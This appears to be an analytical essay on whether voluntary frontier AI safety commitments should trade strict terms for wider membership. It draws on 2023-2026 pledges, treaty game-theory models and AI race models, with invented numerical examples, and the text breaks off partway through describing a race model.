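# Trading stringency for participation in voluntary frontier AI safety commitments

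## The choice between strict pledges and wide membership

Voluntary frontier AI safety commitments are public promises by the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models about how they will test, guard and release those models. Governments and summit hosts organise some of these pledges, and some companies write their own. As with environmental treaties, strict terms tend to deter members, but easy terms may change nothing.

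A current example is the White House accord on internal controls and outside audits, which six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX) signed in September 2026. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called it "morally binding" and announced no means of enforcement. In early December the companies agreed to deadlines. By 31 December each is to form a team that monitors model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim for a first compliance review by an independent board committee. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. LaCasse adds in *UK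 secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the consequences of missing a deadline are unknown.

Suppose one of the six companies has no auditor by its 1 January deadline. The government's AI task force took a hard line in October when it told the companies to report incidents, warning that "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Officials could publicly hold the company to its deadline and risk it leaving, perhaps with a second company following. Or they could accept a promise to have an auditor in March and keep all six, but that would show the other five that deadlines can slip.

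### Stringency, participation and compliance

Stringency, or depth, is how far a pledge requires a signatory to go beyond what it would have done anyway. A promise to run tests that a company already runs has no stringency, however strict the wording. Participation, or breadth, is how many of the relevant actors sign and how much of the risk they account for. Compliance is how fully a signatory keeps its pledge. Under partial compliance, a signatory meets some of its obligations, or meets them late or in part, and stays a member.

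The second half of the definition of participation matters because a headcount can mislead. Ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, while six signed the White House accord. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the ten include Synthesia, which makes AI video avatars, and Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, but not Google or Meta. Both Google and Meta signed the White House accord.

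A made-up example shows why the three quantities need separate counts. Take ten developers, each the source of a tenth of the total risk, and three pledges:

| Pledge | Signatories | Promised cut in each signatory's own risk | Share of the promise kept | Cut in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict and small | 3 of 10 | 60% | All | 18% |
| Easy and wide | 9 of 10 | 20% | All | 18% |
| Strict on paper, loosely kept | 9 of 10 | 60% | One third | 18% |

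The last column is the product of the other three and is the same in every row. Ranking the pledges by number of signatures would put the small pledge last, while checking only whether companies kept their commitments would show no problem with the easy one.

When the organiser of the loosely kept pledge insists on full compliance, the cut in total risk rises to 24% if four of the nine members stay and comply, but falls to 12% if only two do. The break-even point is three. Insisting on full compliance reduces risk further when the share of members who would stay is larger than the share of the promise they now keep. This rule is crude because it assumes that risks simply add up and that a company that leaves returns exactly to its old habits. For some dangers, a single careless developer may be enough to cause the disaster, and then three careful companies out of ten would reduce the risk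 very little.

### Public goods and free riding

A public good is a benefit that its provider cannot withhold from anyone and that one person's enjoyment does not use up. Clean air is the usual example, and a lower chance of an AI catastrophe is another. If a developer spends six months making sure its model will not help a novice build a biological weapon, people everywhere are a little safer, including its competitors, but the developer alone bears the burden of that work. Free riding means benefiting from others' restraint without exercising any.

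Suppose there are five developers, and each one that takes a precaution lowers its own payoff by 3 but raises the payoff of all five, including itself, by 1 each. If all five take the precaution, each gets 5 − 3 = 2. If none does, each gets 0. A developer that skips it while the other four take it gets 4, and one that takes it alone gets 1 − 3 = −2. Whatever the others do, a developer is 2 better off skipping the precaution, so five self-interested developers all skip it and get 0 each instead of 2.

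This five-player example is a prisoner's dilemma, and the policy researcher and forecaster Peter Wildeford describes the AI industry as one too. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, he argues that companies that ignore safety save its cost, move faster, and can take market share from careful companies. That makes the AI case worse than the five-player example, where the others lose only the benefit of the precaution that a free rider skipped.

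Within one country, a government can end the dilemma by law. A voluntary pledge has no such authority behind it, so to last it has to be a self-enforcing agreement, one that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

### Five kinds of leniency

An organiser can make five kinds of concession to keep reluctant members. Critics who call a pledge "watered down" usually don't distinguish between them.

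1. A low common standard. Everyone has the same duties and the duties are light. Anthropic considered a version of this for its own policy when the safeguards it had planned for future models began to look out of reach for one company. Easy definitions would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote, and it chose another route.
2. Different standards for different members. An organiser can set lighter terms for some, or members can set their own. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company defines the thresholds beyond which it would regard a risk as intolerable. Where parties set their own targets and then compare targets and results in public, the arrangement is known as pledge and review.
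3. Signing only some parts. In 2025 xAI signed one of the three chapters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the one on safety and security.
4. Escape clauses, which let a signatory lower its standard in stated circumstances, such as a rival's failure to match it. The Seoul text has a mild one: companies owe the public an account of how they carry out their promises, except where that would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society.
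5. Overlooking breaches. The text stays as strict as ever and the organiser lets a shortfall pass.

The first four affect stringency, and a careful reader can find them in the text or the list of signatures. A company that invokes an escape clause still complies fully. Only overlooking breaches lowers compliance, and outsiders cannot detect this without some way of checking what companies do.

A lapse in compliance can also turn into a change in the standard. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and reported several small shortfalls, including a round of model evaluations that it finished three days after the three-month limit. The company judged the risk minimal and said that the delay had improved the tests. It then extended the limit to six months, under which the same delay would not have counted as a breach.

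### The main pledges, 2023 to 2026

- July 2023: Seven companies promised the White House to test their models for cyber and biological dangers, but not, as Ee and O’Brien note in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, how the results would affect release.
- September 2023: Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- May 2024: Sixteen organisations signed the Seoul commitments and promised to publish safety frameworks, that is, policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do on finding them.
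- February 2025: Fifty-eight countries, China among them but not the US or the UK, signed a declaration on "open" and "ethical" AI, as reported in The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025).
- July 2025: The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may choose to sign.
- February 2026: Anthropic rewrote its policy and made some of its promises depend on competitors.
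- June 2026: A US executive order asked developers to give the government up to 30 days with frontier models before release, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*.
- September 2026: Six companies signed the White House accord, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list under its published title, "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence".
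- November 2026: Ten companies and six countries signed the Paris Call, with promises of shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but no shared risk limits.
- December 2026: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles, ten broad principles that followed a meeting with King Charles III.

### Three positions

Observers of these pledges disagree about how to handle a reluctant developer, and three answers recur. One is to get every developer to join on terms it will accept and tighten those terms later. Wildeford makes the fullest case for starting this way. Writing from the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, as companies were releasing the frameworks they had promised in Seoul, he called voluntary commitments "a beginning rather than an end". His model is aviation, where airlines first adopted safety practices through industry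 associations, and those practices later became the foundation for federal rules. A voluntary period shows which safeguards are workable before they become law, and Wildeford thinks laws written too early can do serious harm. He cites the US National Environmental Policy Act, whose full reviews sometimes take more than four or five years and have held up clean energy projects.

In this argument, wide participation adds legal pressure, because judges deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what comparable companies do. Once a safeguard is common in the industry, even if not universal, a developer that lacks it is easier to sue, whether or not it signed a commitment. Wildeford also counts on reputation, since a company that backslides in public invites outrage and government action, provided that people are paying attention.

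The plan needs a ratchet, a rule or practice by which obligations start low and can only tighten. Wildeford offers no mechanism beyond public pressure and the prospect of legislation, and his own examples show promises getting weaker. Google said in 2018, after staff protests over the military contract Project Maven, that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. By 2021 it was part of a $1.2 billion contract with Israel that suggested a turn back towards national security work, and in early 2025 it removed the promise altogether. AI may also have less time than aviation, which had decades to move from custom to law. Older industries could learn from disasters too, as when a dam collapse that killed 78 people in 1911 led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law. Wildeford doubts that AI will allow many lessons of that kind, and concludes that governments may have to step in earlier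 than they normally would.

Wildeford defends starting with voluntary commitments but does not argue for leniency towards members who fall short. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came closer to the organiser's version when, according to Duball, he told reporters after the White House meeting "that this is a start". As early as 2023, Ee and O’Brien left open whether the first White House pledges would prove "a building block for or a blocker to regulation".

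The opposite approach is to keep the standard and let companies that won't meet it leave. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine AI companies for the nonprofit, comes closest to this position. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain red lines. They called this a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and they want Anthropic and Google DeepMind to restore what those companies dropped. The reviewers do not say that a company that refuses should leave, and they have little need to, because an index has no members to lose. It failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral in July 2026 and can still go on grading them.

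Anthropic holds the remaining position, that strict promises should depend on what rivals do. Its 2023 policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, whatever its rivals did, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Since February 2026 the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, citing a "collective action problem". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". So Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a clear lead over everyone else, it will delay for as long as it believes the lead is significant. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained catastrophic risk, it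 will delay until it has done the same.

A conditional commitment is a promise that binds only if named others act likewise. It is easy to confuse with the "if-then commitment" that the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, described in a 2024 primer: if a model has a certain dangerous capability, then certain safeguards must be in place, with a delay if necessary. An if-then commitment depends on what the developer finds in its own model, not on what rivals do. Anthropic's 2023 policy was an if-then commitment.

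The five-developer example shows why a developer might make its pledge conditional on what rivals do. If each developer takes the precaution only when the other four do, one that skips it no longer gets 4, because the others stop too and everyone gets 0. Keeping the promise gives each developer 2. A minimum participation clause, under which an agreement binds nobody until enough parties have joined, applies the same idea at signing. Both devices require members to know what the others are doing, and Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether its conditions apply.

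## Treaty models: why strict agreements stay small and what changes that

Since the early 1990s, economists have modelled agreements that nobody can enforce, mostly pollution treaties. In the standard model, if a treaty's members do what is best for them as a group, the treaty will have at most three members, however many countries share the problem. Later models drop various assumptions, and in several of them a treaty with lower standards achieves more than a stricter one.

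These models capture the position of a company deciding whether to sign a safety pledge. The company pays for its own safety work, everyone shares the benefit, and nobody can force it to join or stay. The models leave out much of what happens between AI companies, above all competition for customers.

### A strict coalition stops at three

Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, derives the result in its simplest form. Each party chooses how much effort to put towards a shared goal. Each unit of effort gives every party the same benefit, regardless of who makes it or how much effort has already been made. Only the party making the effort bears the cost, which grows with the square of that effort, so each additional unit costs more than the last.

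Take ten identical parties and call the effort that each would make on its own 1 unit. With suitable scaling, a party's payoff is the total effort of all ten minus half the square of its own effort. (The ten parties are an invented illustration of the formulas, and the numbers are not estimates for any real pledge.)

If each of the ten parties acts alone, it raises its effort until the burden of a little more would equal the benefit to itself, which happens at 1 unit. Total effort is then 10, and each party gets 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. If all ten chose the effort that is best for the group, each would count the benefit to all ten and raise its effort to 10 units. Total effort would be 100, and each party would get 100 − 50 = 50.

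Each party now decides whether to join a coalition. Each of the coalition's m members contributes m units of effort, the amount that is best for the members as a group, while outsiders still contribute 1 unit. The coalition is stable, or self-enforcing, if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

A member that leaves cuts its effort from m units to 1 and saves (m² − 1)/2 in costs. But total effort falls by 2(m − 1). Half of that fall is the leaver's own cut. The other half comes from the m − 1 members who remain: each now has one partner fewer to benefit, so each drops from m units to m − 1. Staying is worthwhile only if

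(m² − 1)/2 ≤ 2(m − 1),

which simplifies to m + 1 ≤ 4, or m ≤ 3.

| Members | Effort by each member | Total effort | A member's payoff if it stays | Its payoff if it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 22 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 30 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 50 | 81.5 |

With three members, each does equally well by staying or leaving, so the coalition is only just stable. Total effort is 16 units, not much better than the 10 the parties would make with no agreement. The seven outsiders get 15.5 each, more than the members do, and one that joined would get only 14.

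Lowering the cost of effort or raising its value does not change the limit on membership because, as Harstad points out, the costs and benefits of membership grow in proportion. The exact limit does, though, depend on the shape of the cost and benefit curves. *Modesty Pays* (Finus 2004) finds a limit of two members with a different benefit function, and Karp and Simon study shapes that allow large coalitions. Since many real treaties have far more than three members, economists speak of a "paradox of international agreements".

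### Modesty may pay

Finus doubts that treaty members do what is best for the group. Many environmental treaties set targets well below that level, so the model should allow for lower effort. It can do this by assuming that members take on only a fixed fraction of the jointly best effort, whatever the size of the coalition. If the fraction is one half, each member of a coalition of six would make 3 units of effort instead of 6. *Modesty may pay!*, by Finus and Maus, developed the idea further and gave it its current name.

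For the ten parties it works out as follows.

| Share of the jointly best effort | Members | Effort by each member | Total effort | Payoff of each member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 |
| 65% | 5 | 3.25 | 21 | 16.0 |
| 56% | 6 | 3.4 | 24 | 18.5 |
| 35% | 10 | 3.5 | 35 | 28.9 |
| 20% | 10 | 2 | 20 | 18.0 |

At about 35%, all ten parties stay in, and total effort is about 35, more than twice the strict coalition's total. Everybody gains, including the seven former free riders, who go from 15.5 to 28.9. Going below 35% only reduces total effort, because there is nobody left to attract.

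Calling this wide agreement "modest" is slightly misleading, because it is more stringent than the strict coalition. Each of its ten members makes 3.5 units of effort, compared with 3 for each member of the strict coalition and the 1 unit that each would make anyway. The agreement is modest only relative to the 10 units that would be best for a group of ten.

It still falls far short of 100, and adding parties doesn't close the gap. The highest standard that keeps every party in stays below 4 units each however many there are, while the best level of effort per party equals the number of parties. Leniency also adds less effort when there are few parties. With five parties instead of ten, total effort is 5 with no agreement, 11 with a strict coalition of three, about 16 with the highest standard that keeps all five, and 25 at best. The number of frontier AI developers is closer to five than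 to the 190 or so countries that the treaty models are meant to describe.

Finus also found that the outcome depends on whether a strict coalition already exists. If one does, outsiders will join a laxer coalition only if total effort rises, because they would be taking on new costs and need something in return. Without an existing coalition, the parties may settle on easy terms that achieve less than the strict coalition would have. This cannot happen with the cost and benefit curves used here, but Finus could not rule it out in general.

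### What happens when a member leaves

A low standard keeps all ten parties in the agreement only because the others would reduce their effort if one left. A party that leaves the 35% agreement saves 5.6 in costs, and its own cut lowers total effort by 2.5 units, which is not enough to deter it. But the jointly best effort is smaller for nine parties than for ten, so each of the remaining nine cuts its effort by 0.35 units, lowering the total by another 3.15. The combined loss of 5.65 units makes leaving slightly worse than staying.

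Now suppose that the nine keep doing exactly what they promised. Pledges with a fixed text work this way, since a company's promise to hire an auditor by 31 December stays the same when another signatory leaves. If the obligation is k units, a company that leaves saves (k² − 1)/2 and loses only its own contribution to the total, k − 1, so it gains by leaving whenever k is above 1. No standard that requires more than the parties would do alone can therefore keep them in. *Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties* (Harstad and Kessler, 2024) proves the same result in a more general model, in which no country with ordinary preferences joins a convention whose obligations stay the same however many others sign.

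At the other extreme, the whole agreement lapses as soon as anyone leaves. A member making 10 units then gets 50 by staying and 9.5 by leaving, so it stays. Even the strictest useful standard keeps all ten parties in. But the threat to end the agreement may not be believable. If one party left anyway, the other nine could keep the agreement going and get 41.5 each, or end it and get 9.5 each. A party that expects them to keep it going will leave.

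Leaving can also bring a penalty outside the agreement, such as a damaged reputation or a lost government contract. With a fixed obligation of k units, the penalty has to be at least (k − 1)²/2 to keep a member in. That is 0.5 for an obligation of 2 units, 8 for 5 units and 40.5 for 10 units. A lower standard does help here, since halving the extra effort (k − 1) cuts the necessary penalty to a quarter. Several models add a reputational loss of this kind and find larger coalitions. Finus is not very impressed by this result because it follows almost directly from the assumption, and cites the US withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol as a reason to doubt that reputation is strong enough. Finus has similar doubts about tying an environmental treaty to a trade agreement, because countries would find it hard to shut a partner out of trade for refusing to sign something else.

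In some models, leaving has more credible consequences. In one that Harstad describes, the members can choose how long their agreement lasts. If a party drops out, the others sign only for a short period, because they expect it back and don't want to lock in the smaller group. But under a short agreement, each member invests less in clean technology, since a party that has already invested will get a tougher target in the next round. The lower investment also hurts the party that dropped out. This discourages leaving without requiring anyone to act against its own interest, so the coalition can be much larger than three.

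Foresight can have the same effect. The standard model assumes that a party which leaves expects everyone else to stay. Suppose instead that it considers who would leave next, and that those who leave cannot come back. A coalition of four still loses a member, because the remaining three would hold together. But if one of five left, the remaining four would shrink to three and the leaver's payoff would fall from 17.5 to 15.5, so it stays. By the same reasoning, coalitions of six and seven would shrink to five, and the next stable size is eight. Eight of the ten parties would then stay in on the strictest terms, and total effort would be 66, almost twice what the lenient agreement achieves. The case for leniency therefore depends partly on parties being short-sighted. It is hard to say whether AI companies are short-sighted in this sense, but it is easy to imagine one signatory leaving and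 a rival following it.

#### Minimum participation clauses

A minimum participation clause creates the same threat before the agreement starts, and its threshold in effect fixes the number of members. If all ten have to join, each party knows that its refusal would leave everyone with 9.5, so all ten sign up to 10 units each. If the clause requires eight, eight sign and two stay out. Each of the eight gets 34, more than the 9.5 it would get by refusing. Each of the other two gets 65.5 and has no reason to join.

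A treaty that can come into force without every state leaves open which states stay out. Gilligan, in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, compares the problem to voting, because every state would like the treaty to come into force on other states' signatures, but if too many wait, it never does. A clause that requires every state to sign avoids this problem but gives each state a veto. It also gives the other states a reason to amend the clause when one refuses. If nine of ten states have signed and the tenth refuses for good, the nine would each gain 32 by lowering the threshold to nine, and the tenth may expect them to do so. A clause that applies only when the treaty comes into force also does nothing about members that leave later, unless the agreement lapses whenever membership drops below the threshold.

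Finus nevertheless considers these clauses one of the more fruitful additions to the basic model, partly because almost all environmental treaties have one. None of the main AI pledges described so far is known to have one.

### Different terms for different parties

The models so far assume that all parties are alike and that all members have the same obligation. Gilligan argues that the trade-off between wide and deep agreements comes from the second assumption.

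The argument starts from an earlier model by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, in which eleven states, ranked from most to least eager, vote on a single policy for all members. If all eleven join, they adopt the policy that the sixth state prefers. If only the five most eager join, they adopt the policy that the third state prefers, which is much stricter. Adding reluctant states lowers the standard, but only because all members must share the same one.

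In Gilligan's own model, one state proposes a treaty with a separate limit for each member. In one example with five states, four would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty, and the fifth would emit 2. A treaty among all five lets the fifth state emit 1.34 units, the proposer about 0.51 and the other three 0.11 each, for a total of about 2.2. If the four leave the fifth state out, it still emits 2, and their combined emissions rise from 0.84 to 1.47 because they get less in return for cutting. Including the fifth state on easy terms therefore makes every state except the proposer emit less than it would under a treaty among the four.

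This strong result depends on the demanding assumption that the treaty fails if any invited state refuses, so no state can stay outside and benefit from the others' cuts. Gilligan acknowledges that this removes the incentive to free ride and calls it a limitation of the model. The point about uniform standards does not depend on the unanimity rule. Suppose that, of the ten parties with fixed obligations in the earlier example, five would lose enough by leaving that they would accept 5 units each, while the other five would accept only 2. A strict common standard keeps the first five, and the others leave and contribute 1 unit each, for a total of 25 + 5 = 30. A low common standard keeps all ten and yields 20. Separate standards yield 25 + 10 = 35. If only two parties would accept 5 units, the totals would be 18, 20 and 26. Which common standard achieves more depends on the mix of parties,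 but separate standards achieve more than either.

An organiser who offers different terms to different parties needs to know which ones are truly reluctant, and Gilligan's model assumes that everyone knows this. In practice, parties gain from being reluctant. Harstad shows that a party that has invested little in clean technology finds cuts expensive and can hold out for an easier target, so parties invest less before a negotiation. In bad cases they end up worse off than with no agreement. An AI developer with a small safety team could make the same argument for lighter duties, and its competitors would notice if it worked.

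### Pledge and review

Under pledge and review, each party sets its own terms, so it may promise only what it was going to do anyway. Harstad quotes political scientists who expected governments to use their discretion under the Paris Agreement this way.

Harstad's model gives a reason why they might promise more. Each party proposes its own contribution without being sure that the others will accept, ratify or keep to the deal. A low offer raises the risk that the deal fails, so each party offers slightly more than it would like. The larger offers make the deal more valuable to everyone, which gives each party a reason to raise its offer slightly further to protect it. Each party ends up behaving as if it cared about the other members' payoffs, but less than about its own. The weight on the others' payoffs, w, is 1 when members do what is best for the group and 0 when each considers only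 its own payoff.

A party is willing to be a member as long as m ≤ 1 + 2/w. A weight of 1 again gives three members. With a weight of 2/9, all ten parties stay in and each makes 3 units of effort, for a total of 30. That is a little less than the modest agreement's 35, because when a party leaves, each remaining member cuts its effort by only 0.22 units instead of 0.35.

A strict agreement can achieve more than a broad one if enough parties are committed, meaning they would join on any terms. Harstad's example is EU countries, which cannot easily stay out of a treaty that the rest of the EU has joined. If six of the ten parties are committed, a strict agreement among those six produces 36 + 4 = 40, while pledge and review with all ten produces 30. With five committed parties, the two produce the same total. Harstad concludes that the broad, shallow form is better when there are many potential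 members and few are committed. There are few AI developers who could join, which favours strict terms, but the number of committed developers may also be small, which favours shallow ones.

The mechanism also works only if the deal can fail. If a pledge takes effect whatever any one company offers, a company can offer little without putting the deal at risk, and the theory gives no reason to expect more than business as usual. Whether real people raise their offers in this way has to be tested in experiments.

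Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2022), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, extend the same idea to agreements that change over time. In their model, countries gradually build up a stock of a public good, and each member gives its fellow members' welfare a weight between 0 and 1. Any country can join or leave at any moment. Agreements with a low weight attract more members and break up sooner, but still produce more total welfare than small, strict, long-lived ones. If the model has a fixed end date, membership grows over time.

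That last finding is encouraging for anyone who hopes an easy pledge will attract signatories, but it assumes that costs and benefits both rise linearly. Colombo and colleagues chose that assumption because it gives clear-cut results. They mention an earlier model by Rubio and Ulph in which membership shrinks as pollution builds up. The terms don't become stricter on their own in either model, so neither supports the idea of a ratchet.

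### Parties with divided interests

All of these models treat a country as one person with settled wishes. Three others look inside it.

In Harstad and Kessler's model, political parties take turns in government. Each government wants its successors to protect the environment but prefers to put off the expense while it is in office. A treaty lets it bind its successors. Governments will therefore sign a fixed obligation even if it brings them nothing from other countries, which the standard model rules out. The more strongly they favour the present, the more demanding the obligation can be. If a government gives all later years only 80% of the weight that consistent preferences would give them, it will accept up to 50% more effort than business as usual. At 90%, it will accept up to 22% more.

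An obligation that starts later attracts more countries, because one that starts immediately would also burden the government that signs it. But membership grows only if governments have no other way to bind their successors. If they can do so by domestic law, the limit of three members returns. The managers of an AI company might be in a similar position if they feared that a later board would care less about safety, although they could also write the promise into the company's charter.

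Elections can instead give governments a reason to prefer weak treaties. *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) offers this as an explanation for why governments sign so many treaties that lack real enforcement. If a treaty is certain to be kept, or there is no treaty, both political parties will do the same thing after the election, so the treaty wins neither of them votes. If the penalties are too weak to guarantee compliance, a green party will keep the treaty and its rival will not, which gives voters a reason to choose between them. Governments of either party can design a weak treaty that improves their own chances of re-election. They also promise more in it than they otherwise would, to make up for the chance that the promises won't be kept.

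The model has two countries and a single deciding voter, so it is very different from how a company makes decisions. But it shows that strict wording with weak enforcement can suit the signatory, and need not be a concession the organiser makes to keep the signatory in the agreement.

Spycher and Winkler (2022), in *Strategic delegation in the formation of modest international environmental agreements*, model treaties in which voters or parliaments (the "principals") appoint ministers or officials (the "agents") to act for them. In one version, the principals decide whether to join and then appoint the agents who set emissions. If the treaty requires members to count only half of the damage they do to one another, the principals appoint agents who are twice as worried about damage as before. The modest treaty therefore ends up with exactly the same emissions and number of members as a strict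 one.

If the principals first appoint agents, who then decide on membership as well, the result reverses. The agents find the terms easy to accept, so every country joins. The principals anticipate this and appoint greener agents, who then do what is best for the principals as a group. The same lenient treaty therefore produces either no improvement or the best possible outcome, depending on whether the principals or the agents decide on membership. Both results assume that everyone knows the agents' preferences and that a suitably green agent is always available, so they are more a warning about the modesty result than a forecast.

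### Joining and complying

Most of these models also assume that members do what they signed up to. Spycher and Winkler find it odd that countries would be perfectly selfish when deciding whether to join and perfectly cooperative afterwards. They show that an emissions market can resolve this inconsistency if an international agency auctions some of the members' permits and shares the proceeds equally, but AI pledges have no comparable mechanism.

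Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that getting countries to participate in a treaty is harder than getting members to comply. A country that dislikes its obligations can give notice and withdraw, so an agreement must first deter withdrawal. The worst breach a member can plausibly commit is to behave as a non-member would. If the other members can credibly punish that, they can also punish smaller breaches, because these need only smaller punishments, which are more credible. An agreement that can deter countries from staying out therefore needs no extra measures to deter cheating.

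Harstad takes the opposite view. If a party openly stays out, the members immediately do less, but if it signs and then cheats, they keep making their full effort until they find out. In the lenient agreement among ten, a party gets 28.9 whether it stays or leaves, but 32 while it cheats undetected.

The two arguments differ mainly in how quickly a breach is detected. Barrett's holds if the other parties can see a breach as easily as a withdrawal, but for most AI pledges they can't. Anyone can see that a company hasn't signed, whereas a test skipped inside a company may stay hidden for months or permanently. Harstad's order of difficulty therefore seems the better guide for these pledges, at least until outsiders can check what the companies do.

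A strict agreement needs more reliable punishment of cheating than a lenient one. Harstad gives a formula for parties that meet year after year, where cooperation ends and everyone goes back to 1 unit if a party cheats and the others notice. If each of the ten parties values next year's payoff at 60% of this year's, a standard of 10 units holds only if at least two in three breaches are punished, while a standard of 3 units holds if one in twelve is. If they value next year's payoff at 90% of this year's, the figures fall to one in nine and one in 72.

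So an organiser with low standards can tolerate many breaches, but one with high standards can do so only if the members are patient. An AI company that expects the next two years to decide who leads the industry is not patient in this sense.

The punishment in that calculation is a permanent end to cooperation. Barrett thinks such threats are rarely credible, because they hurt those who carry them out and the parties can always renegotiate. If the members suspend cooperation for only one year and then resume, a standard of 10 units never quite holds, even if they detect every breach. A standard of 3 units holds as long as the parties value next year at least one eighth as much as this year.

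This is the reasoning behind what Barrett calls a consensus treaty. Every country with a stake in the outcome joins, and the standard is low enough for credible punishments to protect it. Free riding continues, but now all the members provide too little, whereas before a few provided a lot and the rest provided nothing extra. Full membership therefore doesn't prove that a treaty has solved the problem. Barrett adds that cooperation is often hardest where it would bring the most benefit, because only stiff penalties would work there.

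Barrett recommends the broad, shallow form for problems in which the total cost falls as more parties share the work. In the ten-party example, 35 units of effort cost 61 when spread evenly over all ten, but 134 when three parties bring the total up to 35 and the others contribute 1 unit each. Some AI precautions may be like this, for instance if each company's first tests for dangerous capabilities are cheap and find the most. Others are not, such as security against model theft. If ten companies each put in a third of the security needed to stop a determined thief, none of them may get any protection.

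## Models of risk and competition among AI developers

The treaty models assume that the outcome depends on the sum of everyone's effort, and they leave out competition between the parties. Both simplifications may be unsuitable for AI. Other models drop one or both, and in some of them lenient pledges look much worse.

### How individual efforts combine

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount of a public good need not be the sum of what each person provides. Sometimes it depends on the smallest contribution, and sometimes on the largest. Varian illustrates these cases with city walls in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. A wall's strength may depend on the total work put into it or on the height of its lowest section. If a city has several walls, only the highest may matter.

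AI poses dangers of each kind. If each developer runs a separate risk of an accident, the risks roughly add up. Any signatory that does a little more than before then reduces the total risk, so an organiser should admit weak signatories unless their presence leads the others to do less.

When an attacker can choose between developers, overall safety depends on the developer that makes the least effort. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will look for the capable model with the worst safeguards, so a pledge that leaves out that model's developer achieves little. Varian finds that the developer with the least to gain from safety relative to its costs then sets the level for everyone, because extra effort by the others is wasted. Developers are not tempted to free ride, since one that does less than the others lowers its own protection too. Many levels of effort can be stable, including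 zero, so a pledge can help by getting all developers to expect the highest stable level from each other. Going beyond that level requires getting the developer with the least to gain to do more, perhaps by sharing the cost.

The leading developer's effort can determine overall safety in two ways. First, if one developer invents a safety technique and publishes it, everyone can use it, and inventing it again adds nothing. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) expected free riding to be worst in this best-shot case and mildest in the weakest-link case, and their experiments supported this. Second, the danger may depend on the most capable system anyone has built. Signatures from developers far behind the frontier then add little safety, and loosening the commitments slightly for the leader may reduce safety more than loosening them greatly for everyone else.

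### An invented example with five developers

Suppose that each of five developers has a 2% chance each year of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. A strict pledge attracts two developers and cuts the risk from each to 0.2%. A lenient pledge attracts all five and asks them to cut it to 1%. (All of these numbers are made up.)

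| Pledge | Yearly chance of a disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6% |
| Strict, two sign and comply | 6.3% |
| Lenient, all five comply | 4.9% |
| Lenient, four of five comply | 5.9% |
| Lenient, three of five comply | 6.8% |

The lenient pledge is better if at least four of its five members comply. If only three do, the small strict pledge is slightly better, even though all five members have signed the lenient one.

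The ranking changes if most of the risk comes from the leaders. If two leaders carry 4.5% each and the other three developers 0.3% each, the combined risk is still 9.6%. As before, the strict pledge cuts a signatory's risk to a tenth and the lenient one halves it.

| Pledge | Yearly chance of a disaster |
|---|---|
| Strict, signed by both leaders | 1.8% |
| Strict, signed by one leader and one small developer | 5.5% |
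| Strict, signed by two small developers | 9.1% |
| Lenient, all five comply | 4.9% |
| Lenient, the three small developers don't comply | 5.3% |
| Lenient, one leader doesn't comply | 7.1% |

A strict pledge with two signatures can now be the best option or almost useless, depending on who signs. Overlooking breaches by all three small developers adds 0.4 percentage points to the risk, while overlooking a breach by one leader adds 2.2. If a single leader carried a risk of 8.5% and the other four carried 0.3% each, the total would fall to 2.0% if only the leader signed the strict pledge.

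If an attacker needs only one badly guarded model, the lenient pledge helps only if all five developers comply, and the strict pledge doesn't help at all.

### What a race does to safety

In a race, how careful one developer is affects how careful the others can be without falling behind, which the example leaves out. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race with one winner in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team draws a level of capability at random between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the "enmity" between teams.

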